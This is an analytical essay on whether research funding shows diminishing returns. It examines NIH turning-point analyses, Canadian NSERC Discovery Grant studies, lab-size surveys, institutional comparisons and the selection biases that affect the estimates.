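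The same post argued that NIH should fund as many scientists as possible because productivity follows a "power law", which makes great discoveries less rare than people expect. But the power law here, a × F^b, describes how output changes with funding, while the frequency of extreme discoveries depends on how output varies among grants with the same funding. The exponent b could be 0.5 even if grants of the same size all did about equally well. The post does have separate evidence of extreme results, since a small but noticeable number of grants produced the equivalent of ten or more highly cited papers.

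Lorsch also used a heart-research study to argue for spreading money more evenly. Danthi and colleagues (2015) looked at grants from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the 2009 economic stimulus law, which added to NIH's regular budget. These grants were smaller and shorter than ordinary ones from the same period, but Mairesse and colleagues report that they earned a comparable number of citations per million dollars. Equal output per dollar from small and large grants means constant rather than diminishing returns. The study is more useful as evidence about the number of projects funded (the extensive margin), because it suggests that NIH could fund more of them without a visible drop in output per dollar.

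NIGMS also cited studies of heart research (Lauer and colleagues, 2015) and mental-health research (Doyle and colleagues, 2015) among those in which larger budgets did not bring greater returns on average. That wording is also compatible with constant returns.

### How many investigators are past the turning point

The funding levels at which the main curves turn are easier to compare as total costs, counting each dollar of direct costs as $1.50 in total costs. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

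| Analysis | Turning point as published | Approximate total costs | Output beyond that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg, 2010 | $700,000 direct | $1,050,000 | Plateau or decline |
| Basson, Lorsch and Dorsey, 2016 | $300,000 direct | $450,000 | Flat or nearly flat |
| Lauer and colleagues, 2017 | $400,000 total | $400,000 | Still rising, but more slowly |

In the 2016 analysis, the number of papers stops increasing at about $450,000, whereas in the 2017 analysis, output rises fastest at about $400,000. Wahls treats the two studies as having reached essentially the same conclusion, presumably because these amounts are close, although they describe different things.

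Half of NIH's investigators had more than about $400,000 in total costs in 2015. If output stopped rising at $450,000, somewhat under half of all investigators would be above that level, and NIH could cut a large part of its spending on them without losing any papers. Such a strong claim would need better evidence than two curves, only one of which shows output still rising at that level.

Far fewer investigators have funding at the level of Berg's peak. Of the 25,674 investigators with research project grants in fiscal year 2015, Wahls counted 5,038, or 20%, with more than $800,000 in total costs, and Berg's peak is about $250,000 higher than that. In fiscal year 2025, 3.6% of PIs had four or more research project grants and 1.2% had five or more, according to NIH's *Proposal to Cap the Number of Simultaneous Research Project Grants* (2026). Investigators with the most funding and those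 with the most grants are only partly the same people, because some have one or two very large grants. Wahls says that only about one in five investigators with over $1 million a year has more than three grants.

So few investigators are at the highest funding levels that chance can easily distort the results there. Among the 789 R01s from 2006 that Berg analysed for his work on peer review, the middle half produced between 4 and 11 papers each. If investigators vary about as much, the median for a bin of 25 people is uncertain by two or three papers in either direction. A drop of two papers in the highest bin could then be due to chance, and a real drop of that size could just as easily be missed. Berg's sample is therefore weak evidence about what happens above $700,000, whereas the flattening at lower budgets is based on many more people.

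In its 2026 notice, NIH cited studies as evidence of "diminishing marginal returns" but did not claim that output levels off or declines. The studies do not establish that money causes the pattern. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* objects that they are correlational, and proposes that NIH randomly assign some proposals to a track that favours new investigators and those with a single grant, then compare the results.

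## Canadian evidence on many small grants versus few large ones

Canada is a useful contrast to NIH because its science council has long given modest grants to most applicants. The Discovery Grants from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) support a professor's whole research programme instead of one project, normally for five years. They average C$32,000 a year and do not cover the professor's own salary, according to *Bias in Research Grant Evaluation Has Dire Consequences for Small Universities*. In 2002, 87% of applicants got one, according to Research Money's *Success rates continue downward spiral with latest NSERC Discovery Grants competition* (2010). The US National Science Foundation, whose grants are much larger, funded 23% of its applicants in 2010.

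Because so few applicants are rejected, a comparison among Canadian grantees covers ordinary scientists as well as top ones. But even a "large" grant in these data might be only C$60,000 a year, far below any of the turning points in the NIH analyses, so the Canadian results are more relevant to whether to spread small sums than to whether to award a third R01.

### Grants and output in three disciplines

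Fortin and Currie studied 374 researchers who won Discovery Grants in the 2002 competition: 126 in animal biology, 109 in chemistry, and 139 in ecology and evolution. They added up each researcher's NSERC funding over four years, then counted the papers each published from 2003 to 2006 and the citations those papers had received by March 2012. Starting the count in 2003 allows a year for the funding to take effect. The table gives the exponent b for each measure, with an asterisk marking exponents that differ from 1 by more than chance would explain.

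| Measure of output | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40* | 0.84 | 0.39* |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57* | 0.79 | 0.58* |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22* | 0.22* | 0.43* |

Returns measured in papers clearly diminish in biology and ecology, but may not in chemistry. None of the three citation slopes is statistically distinguishable from 1, so the citation data are compatible with constant returns. The samples are small and each slope has a standard error of about 0.2, so the data are also compatible with strongly diminishing returns. The average of the three citation slopes, weighted by precision, is about 0.85, with a standard error of 0.11. With that slope, doubling a grant is associated with about 80% more citations.

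The slopes for very highly cited papers are probably too low. Many researchers had no such paper, and zero has no logarithm, so analysts have to add a constant, usually 1, to every count before fitting the line. If doubling a researcher's grant raised their count from one to two, returns would be constant and the slope should be 1. Adding 1 changes those counts to two and three, which lowers the measured slope to 0.58.

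Output may be flat at low funding levels, as mentioned earlier, so Fortin and Currie also refitted two of the lines for number of papers without the researchers who had the least money. The slope rose from 0.40 to 0.98 in animal biology above about C$25,000 a year, and from 0.84 to 1.12 in chemistry above about C$16,000. They maintain that many small grants still do better, but slopes so close to 1 give no reason to prefer either policy. Most of the diminishing returns in animal biology come from researchers with very small grants who published about as much as those with somewhat larger ones.

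One possible reason is that these researchers had other money. Fortin and Currie had no information on most outside sources, and they argue that outside funding would change their conclusions only if people who did well at NSERC did badly elsewhere. That claim is too strong, because even equal outside funding would lower the measured slope. If everyone has C$30,000 a year from other sources, someone whose NSERC grant doubles from C$30,000 to C$60,000 has only 50% more money in total. A slope of 0.40 on the NSERC grant alone would then correspond to about 0.68 on total funding. If outside money instead rises faster than NSERC money, as they think likely, the true slope is lower than the one they measured.

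Fortin and Currie could check one source of funding outside NSERC, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR). Some of the researchers also had CIHR grants, which were typically much larger, but they had no more impact than colleagues with the same NSERC funding and nothing from CIHR. This result is more striking than most of the slopes because the difference in money was large. Fortin and Currie conclude that Canada gains nothing by letting researchers draw on more than one council. However, health research may cost more per paper, and a sample of this size could miss a moderate difference.

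Fortin and Currie found that funding explained between 3% and 28% of the variation in output between researchers, depending on the measure. A researcher's output over the previous four years was a much better predictor. Researchers whose grants rose in the second half of the decade did not publish more as a result. Fortin and Currie infer that review panels cannot pick or steer future high performers.

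The rises in grant size may have been too small to test this. NSERC's *2009 Competition Statistics* (2009) show that as late as 2008 most renewed grants were within about 10% of their previous size. If the earlier rounds were similar, a typical rise of 10% at b = 0.4 would add 4% to output, or about half a paper for someone who publishes twelve. That is too little to detect against the normal variation in a researcher's output. The result also doesn't show that panels choose badly, since a panel might raise the grant of someone who was already very productive and stayed so. Ebadi and Schiffauerova modelled the output of funded Canadian scientists and engineers from 1996 to 2010 in *How to boost scientific production?* (2016), and did find that funding raised both the number and the quality of papers.

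### One large grant or two half-size ones

Fortin and Currie's results favour smaller grants even for a funder that cares more about outstanding papers than total output. They compared one researcher who had twice the average funding with two who each had the average. The richer researcher's best paper should attract 58% more citations than the best paper of either of the others taken alone. But researchers with equal grants differ so much that the better of two is usually well ahead of a typical one, so the richer researcher's best paper had 14% fewer citations than the best paper from the pair. The pair also produced 20% more high-impact papers.

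The 14% figure depends on the slope, b. The numbers imply that the better of two average researchers outperforms a single one by about 84%, so the large grant would do better if b for the best paper were above roughly 0.88. The estimates for biology and ecology are well below that, but the estimate for chemistry, 0.79 with a standard error of 0.18, is too close to show which option does better.

The comparison also uses two researchers chosen at random. Since output persists from one period to the next, a funder can choose better by looking at past publications, and one researcher with a strong record might produce more than a random pair. But the funder could also split the grant equally between two researchers with strong records.

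### Clauset's objection

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, objected on his blog in 2013 that Fortin and Currie treat all scientific questions as if they were the same size. Some questions need expensive equipment and many people, and the answer may still fill only a few papers. The search for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists found with a multi-billion-dollar accelerator, is the extreme case. If larger grants go to harder questions, papers per dollar will fall as grants grow, even when the harder questions are the better use of money. Counting citations instead of papers doesn't fully solve the problem, because few groups can work on a very expensive question, so few will cite the result. Clauset was sympathetic to small grants but thought these data could not justify them.

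The objection is weaker here than it would be for physics as a whole. Fortin and Currie fitted each discipline separately, so they did not compare ecologists with chemists, and none of the three disciplines depends on accelerators. In its manual, NSERC told reviewers to expect normal research costs in most applications. A separate body, the Canada Foundation for Innovation, pays for major equipment, and its grants are not in the funding totals.

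Still, the slopes give Clauset some support. In all three disciplines, citations rise faster with funding than papers do, as would be expected if better-funded laboratories published fewer but more important papers per dollar. The differences between the slopes imply that doubling a grant is associated with 23% to 28% more citations per paper.

The remaining gap is not large. In animal biology, b is 0.40 for papers, so for returns to be constant, each paper from a laboratory with twice the money would have to be worth about 1.5 times as much as a paper from the smaller one. Citations per paper already account for a factor of 1.28, so returns would be constant if the richer laboratory's papers had about 18% more value that citations miss. The data do not rule that out. Clauset's argument therefore undermines the claim that small grants produce more science per dollar in these fields, but it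 provides no evidence that large grants produce more. Someone who wants to concentrate funding would still have to show that the extra value exists.

### All the researchers in Quebec

Mongeon and colleagues avoided two weaknesses of the earlier study by including 12,720 researchers and counting grants from more than 900 organisations, C$8.1 billion in all, instead of from a single council. They divided each grant equally among the people on the application and used annual averages for both funding and output. For the whole sample, the slopes (b) relating output to funding were very low, from 0.08 to 0.32. At b = 0.32, doubling a researcher's funding would go with only 25% more output.

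These slopes changed a great deal when the team removed outliers. It dropped every researcher whose Cook's distance, a measure of how far the fitted line moves when that researcher is left out, was above a standard cut-off.

| Field and measure | b, all researchers | b, without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Health: papers | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Health: top-cited papers | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering: papers | 0.32 | 0.92 |
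| Natural sciences and engineering: top-cited papers | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences: papers | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Social sciences: top-cited papers | 0.08 | 0.38 |

In natural sciences and engineering, sharply diminishing returns become nearly constant for papers and increasing for top-cited papers, even though the sample shrank by only 60 people, from 3,142 to 3,082.

The likely cause is the researchers without grants, who make up a fifth of the sample. A logarithmic regression can include them only if the analyst assigns them some small positive amount of funding, and the amount chosen can determine the result. Suppose researchers with no grant publish 0.2 papers a year and those with C$50,000 publish one. With the same researchers and papers, the slope between the two groups is 0.15 if the analyst enters "no grant" as C$1, 0.41 at C$1,000, and exactly 1 at C$10,000.

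The standard errors in Mongeon and colleagues' results also suggest that the second regression dropped most of the 379 unfunded researchers in natural sciences and engineering, as well as the outliers. For papers in that field, the standard error rose from 0.009 to 0.040 after the outliers were removed. Losing 2% of a sample would not normally cause such a rise, but a much narrower range of log funding would. If most of the unfunded researchers were dropped, 0.92 describes how output varies among people who have grants, while 0.32 mostly reflects the difference between having a grant and having none. The higher figure is then the better guide to grant size, and it is close to what Fortin and Currie found for chemistry.

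But the second set of slopes excludes outliers, among them the 20 best-funded researchers in each field, who are at the centre of the dispute. In natural sciences and engineering, these 20 received 22% of the field's money over fifteen years. On average, they had 40 times as much funding as everyone else and published 5 times as many papers, or about an eighth as many papers per dollar. In health, the top 20 had 27 times the money and published 6 times the papers. In the social sciences, they had 32 times the money and published 19 times the papers, a much smaller drop in papers per dollar. The top 20 in natural sciences and engineering also had slightly lower field-normalised citations than their average colleague (0.73 against 0.79), so the quality of their papers did not make up for the lower output per dollar.

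This comparison needs no logarithms, so the problem of the zeros does not affect it, and it is the study's strongest evidence against very large budgets. Taken at face value, it implies that redistribution would greatly increase output. The 20 best-funded researchers in natural sciences and engineering produced about 3% as many papers as everyone else combined. Sharing out their money would raise everyone else's funding by 28% and output by 8% if b = 0.32, or by 26% if b = 0.92.

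This result should be read with some caution, because Mongeon and colleagues looked up the top 20 and found that most were older researchers with senior administrative posts. In natural sciences and engineering, many were deans and heads of department. A dean may join an application to improve its chances and leave the research to the other applicants. Dividing the grant equally then credits the dean with money that someone else spends, while the resulting papers appear under the other person's name. If a funder took away such a grant, the field would lose those papers too.

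The team drew locally fitted curves, with and without the outliers, which give a rough idea of where returns change. In most cases output rises steeply up to about C$50,000 a year in funding and more slowly after that. In health it keeps rising throughout, while in the social sciences it is roughly flat above C$50,000. In natural sciences and engineering it rises until about C$300,000 and then declines, although few researchers have that much funding and the curve is least reliable there. The main exception at the low end is field-normalised citations in health, where having a grant makes a clear difference but its size matters little.

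Redistributing funding would offer less benefit if the best-funded researchers were also the most productive. Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues (2010), in *Which scientific elites?*, found that only 3.2% of 13,479 Quebec professors were in the top tenth by papers, citations, number of funded projects and total funding at once. In an earlier version of the study, *Which Scientific Elite?* (Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues, 2009), about 42% of the best-funded tenth were also in the top tenth for papers, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Half of the best-funded tenth were in the top tenth for neither papers nor citations.

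Funding in Quebec is loosely related to output. Some of the mismatch reflects differences in research costs, since a historian can publish a great deal without a laboratory, and costs vary even within one broad field. Funding is also not unusually concentrated by the standards of science. The top 14% of professors received 80% of the money, while the top 10% received 80% of the citations.

### A baseline grant for everyone

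In 2009 Dick Gordon and Bryan Poulin proposed the most radical version of "many small", in which NSERC would drop the competition and give every qualified researcher C$30,000 a year, the size of its average grant. According to *Why eliminate the peer-review of baseline grants?* (2009), they estimated that preparing an application and having it rejected cost C$40,000, so funding everyone would be cheaper than deciding whom to refuse. Universities had already vetted these researchers when they hired them, and journals would judge the results. In a comment on the same page, Gordon added that baseline grants would use about half of an agency's funds, leaving the rest for competitions over larger projects.

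Roorda's published reply, which Fortin and Currie cite alongside the proposal, put the real cost of peer review at less than 5% of a baseline grant, which would make the original ratio too high by a factor of 26. Gordon and Poulin answered that the proposal did not depend on the cost of review, because dividing the budget evenly among the 10,000 people qualified to apply would give each C$41,000.

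That is hard to reconcile with NSERC's own figures. In 2008, 71% of applicants received an average of about C$30,000. Dividing the money equally among all of that year's applicants would have given each C$20,988, or little more than C$10,000 if only half the money had been set aside for baseline grants.

Even at C$21,000, the change could raise output. The gain from splitting the money further depends on the slope, b, and on how productive the rejected applicants are. The previous winners would each lose 29% of their money. At b = 0.4, total output would still rise if the rejected applicants were at least 36% as productive as the winners on the same budget. At b = 0.84, they would have to be 82% as productive. These thresholds assume that rejected applicants produce nothing without a grant, but many publish anyway, so the true thresholds are higher. If the slopes for papers are right, the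 case for a baseline grant is therefore fairly good in ecology and doubtful in chemistry.

The idea still comes up in Canadian politics. In a 2024 brief to the House of Commons science committee, *Federal government funding distribution among Canada's post-secondary education institutions*, Bégin-Caouette, Benhassine and Nakano Koga asked governments to discuss core funding for all professors until they win a grant. This would cost much less than funding everyone, including grant holders. They repeat the claim that running the existing programmes costs more than the grants are worth, but don't mention the reply to it.

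### What NSERC did

While these studies were under way, NSERC moved somewhat toward fewer, larger grants. In the 2009 competition, the success rate fell from 71.3% to 63.8%, the average grant rose from C$29,818 to C$34,311, and grants rose or fell much more at renewal than before. The number of established researchers who lost their grants at renewal rose from just under 243 to 396. In 2010 the success rate fell again, to 58%. Research Money attributes that drop to more returning applicants, better applications and a flat budget.

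When money ran short, NSERC let its committees decide how to divide it. According to *NSERC responds*, published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers, most chose smaller grants for more people, while the chemistry committee chose somewhat larger grants for fewer. Fortin and Currie found the highest slopes for papers and citations in chemistry, so the committee's choice was at least consistent with the evidence.

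The programme has changed little since then. NSERC later evaluated it and judged the basic approach of giving modest grants to many researchers to be sound. According to NSERC (2025), 63% of 3,375 applicants in the 2025 competition were successful, and the average grant was C$46,967 a year. That is 37% more than in 2009, an increase no greater than inflation. NSERC has also added a two-year grant of C$22,000 a year for applicants at small universities who fall just below the cut-off. In the latest round, NSERC gave individual Discovery Grants to 2,312 researchers (*Minister Joly announces over $630 million federal investment in Canadian research*).

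Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026), in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, see signs of growing concentration. Across NSERC's awards from 2001 to 2024, total funding rose but the number of funded projects fell, especially after 2017. But their count includes student awards and partnerships with industry. The number of Discovery Grants has not shown the same decline, with 2,066 awarded in 2009, 2,125 in 2025 and more in the latest round. If Canadian research money is becoming more concentrated, this is probably due to the other programmes.

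## Lab headcount, institutions and funders in other countries

The NIH and Canadian studies measured laboratories by their funding. Counting people instead avoids the problem of grants missing from the data, because a postdoc is counted no matter who pays the salary. Counting people is also a more direct test of Lorsch's argument that a PI can supervise only a limited number of people.

### What one more person adds

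Cook and colleagues emailed 2,849 heads of biology groups at British universities in 2012 and 2013 and asked how many people worked for them. About one in seven sent a usable answer. The average group had 7.3 people, including the PI, and published 22 papers in five years. Groups twice as large published only 48% more papers on average (b = 0.57).

In the straight line that best fitted the raw counts, a group published 10.1 papers in five years plus 1.9 for each person other than the PI. Allowing the line to curve did not improve the fit. This suggests that something other than PI fatigue explains why larger groups publish fewer papers per person.

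| People besides the PI | Papers in five years | Papers per person | Papers from one more member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 29.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 48.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Papers per person fall steeply as a lab grows, even though the twentieth member after the PI adds as many papers as the first. The average falls because the PI contributes far more than anyone else, and in a larger group that contribution is spread over more people. The power function does not distinguish the PI from other members, so the falling average appears as diminishing returns.

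On this reading, moving a postdoc from a group of twenty to a group of five would not change the total number of papers. The gain from smaller groups comes only from adding PIs, each of whom contributes about as many papers as five other members. Cook and colleagues therefore favour hiring more PIs unless a PI costs over five times as much as the average postdoc or student, which they think unlikely in Britain. They also warn that the extra PIs would probably be weaker than the current ones. A grant agency that doesn't pay PIs' salaries gains less than the formula implies, because the PIs it turns down are already employed and publish something anyway.

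The gain of 1.9 papers could stay constant even if larger groups strain the PI, provided the most able PIs attract the largest groups and their ability makes up for thinner supervision. The survey may also have missed small, unproductive groups, which had little reason to reply. That would make small groups look more productive than they are and lower b.

Larger groups did not publish noticeably better papers. Doubling a group's size was associated with only a 7% higher journal impact factor and 9% more citations per paper. Grant reported in *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate* that an early draft of the study had put the ideal size at 10 to 15 members based on these measures, but the published version does not repeat the claim.

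For *Bringing the lab back in*, Conti and Liu (2015) used full personnel lists from the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for 1966 to 2000. The lists cover 119 PIs and 5,694 laboratory members, including people who never appeared as authors. According to Howie's *Who to Hire?*, adding one person to an average laboratory was associated with an extra quarter of a paper. The laboratories published about 5.3 papers a year and had between 10 and 14 members, depending on who is counted, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.5 to 0.65, close to the British figure.

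At MIT, however, the gain from each new member shrank as laboratories grew, and it turned negative above 25 people. Most of the laboratories were probably far smaller than that. Fitting a parabola also produces a steadily shrinking gain and an eventual downturn, so the peak at 25 may partly reflect the choice of curve.

### Which members add most

The two studies have very similar estimates of the relative value of different staff. The British figures in the table are the five-year estimates divided by five.

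| One more | Extra papers a year, British groups | Extra papers a year, MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| PhD student | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Technician | No detectable gain | No detectable gain |

In both places a postdoc adds a little over twice as many papers as a student. The British numbers are all higher, perhaps because the papers are more recent and have nine authors on average, so one paper can count for several groups.

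At MIT, postdocs with their own fellowships added more papers (0.29) than those paid from a grant (0.19). Both figures are below the 0.31 for postdocs in general, presumably because they come from a separate regression. Fellows have already won a competition, so the difference may reflect selection more than the source of their funding.

The ranking changes for papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, which made up about 15% of the MIT total. Conti and Liu found that graduate students contributed as much to these papers as postdocs with fellowships, technicians also contributed, and postdocs without fellowships made no detectable difference. Liu suggests that students are better placed to work on long, risky projects. A PI who hired postdocs and no technicians to maximize their number of papers might publish fewer important ones. Headcount is therefore a rough measure of a laboratory's resources,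 as is the number of grants.

Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, found that increases in the number of postdocs were associated with higher research productivity across a range of disciplines at American universities. They expect cuts in federal funding and tighter immigration rules to reduce both postdoc numbers and productivity.

### Output per dollar at rich and poor institutions

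Wahls (2018), in *High cost of bias*, applied the argument about rich laboratories to whole institutions. He compared American institutions that received $3 million to $440 million a year from NIH from 2006 to 2015. Output per dollar fell as funding rose, whether he measured funding per institution, per award or per investigator. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?*, less prestigious institutions had 65% more publications and 35% more citation impact per dollar. Prestigious ones had 65% higher application success rates and 50% larger awards. The sample was small. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) lists 15 institutions, with Harvard, Stanford, Johns Hopkins, the University of California, San Francisco and the University of Pennsylvania as the prestigious five.

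Wahls concludes that distributing funding more equally would produce more science, but his figures are average returns, not marginal ones. The gap is also smaller than it sounds. If the prestigious institutions had ten times as much money as the others, the others' 65% advantage in papers per dollar would correspond to an exponent b of about 0.78, and the prestigious institutions would still publish six times as many papers.

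As in the Canadian data, money from other funders can distort the result. Here it can make papers per NIH dollar fall as NIH funding rises, even when returns are constant. Suppose every institution publishes six papers per million dollars of funding from any source, and each has $5 million a year from funders other than NIH. An institution with $5 million from NIH publishes 60 papers, or 12 per NIH million. One with $100 million from NIH publishes 630, or 6.3 per NIH million, which makes it look about half as efficient.

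Rich universities also have other funding, probably more than poorer ones do. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) studied 78,802 professors at 262 American universities and attributed the higher output of elite faculty to the larger number of funded researchers working with them. If the university pays for some of those researchers, output per NIH dollar should look higher at elite institutions. Wahls found that it was lower, which makes his result harder to dismiss as an accounting error.

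Overhead complicates the ratio further, because universities negotiate different rates with the government. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* (2025) covered 5,143 grants from the National Institute of Mental Health. Each 10% increase in the overhead rate was associated with 0.30 more publications per grant. If "10%" means ten percentage points, the increase raises the total cost of an average grant by about 7%, and publications would rise by the same proportion only if a typical grant produced about four. Larger grants usually produce more than that, so a high rate would lower their output per total dollar even if the laboratory worked just as well.

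Wahls blames reviewers who favour famous institutions. BloombergQuint's *Lesser-Known Universities Do More With Research Money* (2018) offers another explanation. Agencies like to fund follow-ups to past successes, and famous universities like to hire the people behind those successes, so the money goes to ideas that are yielding less and less. If so, moving the money to a less famous university would help only if it were spent on different ideas. Most studies of institutional size, as noted earlier, have found larger universities more productive, so Wahls's result is in the minority among studies of institutions.

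### NIH's own laboratories

NIH also runs its own laboratories. It spent about $5 billion on them in fiscal year 2022, compared with $39 billion on outside grantees. Its in-house (*intramural*) investigators do not apply for grants. A board reviews their past work, usually every four years, and one award can support a whole laboratory. If writing applications and managing several grants were the main limits on output, these laboratories should produce more per dollar than outside (*extramural*) ones.

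Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, studied 1,594 intramural and 97,054 extramural NIH projects that began between 2009 and 2019. They counted total costs and compared projects on similar topics led by investigators with similar records. Outside grantees produced more papers and more field-normalised citations per dollar, while NIH's own laboratories produced more citations in clinical articles per dollar. In the preprint, *Analysis of the comparative strengths of intramural and extramural grant funding mechanisms* (2023), the laboratories' advantage emerged in projects lasting more than four years.

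One explanation, which Zheng and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that NIH hires people whose interests match its medical mission. More research on patients does not seem to be the reason, since the long projects in NIH's laboratories were less focused on humans than those outside NIH.

Intramural projects are also larger, with about 71% receiving at least $1 million in total, compared with 41% of extramural ones. Comparing the two groups is therefore partly a comparison of large projects with small ones. A funder would conclude that the smaller extramural grants were better value if it counted papers, but would conclude the reverse if it counted clinical use.

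One of the paper's reviewers objected that the study counted a publication in full for every outside grant it acknowledged, and so overstated outside grantees' output. Zheng and colleagues replied that most publications acknowledge only one project. The reviewer also pointed out that universities do not recover all their overhead from NIH. Raising the overhead costs by 30% to allow for this narrowed the outside grantees' lead in papers and citations but did not remove it, and it widened the in-house lead in clinical citations. The adjustment leaves out what universities spend on setting up new laboratories. A government deciding how much research to support in each place has to count the costs that NIH does not pay, although NIH itself can reasonably ignore them.

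### Large grants outside North America

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) carried out the broadest review of the question in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*. They selected 92 papers from 3,567 search results and a set of papers they already knew. Nineteen of the 92 compared grant size with scientific performance. Of these, 17 found that returns diminished or levelled off above some size, or that larger grants made no difference or led to worse performance. The other two found that more funding was associated with better results, but neither checked whether the gains shrank for the largest grants.

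The count of 17 studies to 2 overstates the case for small grants. The 17 studies had different results, and one, by Danthi and colleagues, points to constant returns. They are also not independent, since six are analyses by NIH staff, and two of those are Berg's posts about the same investigators. Of the 24 empirical studies in the review, including five on related questions, ten used simple correlations without adjusting for other differences between researchers.

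In South Africa, Fedderke and Goldschmidt compared holders of generously funded research chairs with equally rated researchers who had none. The chairs brought moderate gains, but Aagaard and colleagues report that each additional paper cost 22 times as much, and each additional citation 32 times as much, as for comparable researchers without chairs. A survey of more than 580 organisations in the European Union's research programmes found no significant relation between a project's funding and its papers or patents.

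Several countries have concentrated money in centres of excellence, which give selected groups large grants. Aagaard and colleagues cite a Danish study by Bloch and colleagues (2016) as evidence that such centres benefit science and that returns are flat or diminishing above a certain size. Both can be true if growth helps a centre at first and then helps less. Among 12 Scandinavian centres, groups that were already distinguished benefited less than those with less recognition. In Japan, centre funding was associated with higher output in four of eight fields.

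Germany's Excellence Initiative concentrated funding on selected universities, most of which were already average or leading institutions. *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"*, a 2025 article on the initiative, cites earlier studies that found more publications but lower scientific impact, and a loss of efficiency in teaching and research at the funded universities.

Funding can also become concentrated without anyone choosing it. In Denmark, 7,539 recipients shared 52.9 billion kroner of competitive funding, an average of about 7 million each, according to *Koncentration eller spredning?* ("Concentration or dispersal?"). In *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, Madsen and Aagaard (2020) found that a small elite received a disproportionate share, which they attribute partly to funders applying similar criteria without coordinating.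 A laboratory that wins several grants, each of a sensible size, may therefore be well past the point where returns fall.

### Where returns are constant or rising

Studies in Germany, France and Mexico found that output grew more slowly than group size, as it did in Britain. But Cook and colleagues also cite two studies, one of Norwegian microbiologists and another covering three biomedical institutions, in which papers rose roughly in proportion to headcount. They suspect that the second study had too little data to detect a decline.

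Research teams, which may include several PIs, show no consistent pattern in returns to scale. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* covers 12 papers on teams. Three found increasing returns, three diminishing and three constant. Two found that returns rose and then fell, and one was unclear. Increasing returns are common only among whole universities.

That is compatible with diminishing returns in a single laboratory. A university usually grows by hiring more PIs, who bring their own ideas and papers and can share equipment, while a laboratory grows by adding people under the same PI.

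## How selection, attribution and output measures bias the estimates

Most of the studies so far compare different researchers, and those with large budgets differ from those with small ones in more than money. More capable researchers win more grants, which makes the exponent b look higher than it is within any one laboratory. Gaps and errors in the funding records mostly make b look lower.

### Selection and the slope of 1

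Suppose three chemists would publish two, four and six papers if each received $100,000, and b is 0.5 for all three laboratories. Under the division rule derived earlier, the funder gets the most papers by funding them in proportion to the square of their ability.

| Chemist | Papers on $100,000 | Best budget | Papers on that budget | Papers per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $100,000 | 2 | 2 |
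| B | 4 | $400,000 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 6 | $900,000 | 18 | 2 |

All three publish two papers per $100,000, but doubling any one of their budgets would bring only 41% more papers. An analyst who plotted papers against budgets on logarithmic scales would find a slope of 1 and might wrongly conclude that returns are constant.

The result holds for any b below 1. In the best division, the marginal return a × b × F^(b−1) has the same value, λ, for everyone. Multiplying both sides by F/b gives:

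a × F^b = (λ/b) × F

The left side is the researcher's output, so output is proportional to funding however sharply returns diminish in each laboratory.

More generally, the observed slope is b + s, where s is the percentage by which ability rises when funding rises by one percent. If the funder used a lottery, s would be zero and the slope would equal b. If the funder divided the money perfectly, s would be 1 − b and the slope would be 1. If b is 0.5, a funder who gave money in proportion to ability would give the ablest investigators too little, and the slope would be 1.5.

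A slope near 1 is therefore weak evidence of what happens inside a laboratory, but it does help show how well the funder has divided the money. If b is the same everywhere, the next dollar always yields the same fraction of a laboratory's average return. A slope below 1 means that richer laboratories produce less per dollar, so they also produce less from the next dollar, and the funder would increase total output by moving money to poorer ones. The funder can draw this conclusion without knowing b, but only if b is the same in every laboratory. If b were 0.6 in a large laboratory and 0.4 in a small one, the large one could publish a third fewer papers per dollar and still produce as much from its next dollar.

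In *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, the study of 240 PIs at a selective American university, Mairesse and colleagues estimated the slope with and without selection. For papers, the slope was 0.44 when they compared PIs with one another. It was 0.33, the figure mentioned earlier, when they compared each PI with his or her own record in other years, which removes lasting differences in ability. The difference of 0.11 is an estimate of s and implies that a PI with twice the funding was about 8% abler. At b = 0.33, a PI would have to be 59% abler to justify twice the money. On these figures, funding was far more concentrated than ability justified, although some of the gap may arise because the comparison mixes departments from engineering to biology.

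Selection matters more when the output measure includes quality. PIs with twice the funding had a 9% higher average journal impact factor, but when the same PI's funding doubled over time, the average fell by 7%. For papers weighted by impact factor, the slope falls from 0.57 across PIs to 0.22 within the same PI, so selection accounted for more than half of the apparent return.

The adjustment also makes a big difference among the best-funded PIs. Measured against the fitted curve, those with $1.5 million to $2 million a year did about four times as well as those with under $100,000, but only about twice as well after Mairesse and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between PIs. Unadjusted comparisons are therefore least reliable for the very large laboratories that a funding cap would affect most.

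### When past output wins present grants

Comparing each PI's output over time does not control for changes during a career. A PI whose experiments suddenly go well will publish more for several years and will probably win a larger grant during that time. Funding and output then rise together in the data, even if the larger grant contributed nothing. Economists call this endogeneity, meaning that funding depends on the output it is supposed to explain, or on something that drives both.

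Selection can cause a large error. Suppose money has no effect on output, but review panels reward past papers and productive people stay productive. If the correlation between log funding and log output is 0.5 and the two have the same variance, regressing log output on log funding gives a slope b of 0.5. An analyst would report diminishing returns when the true b is zero.

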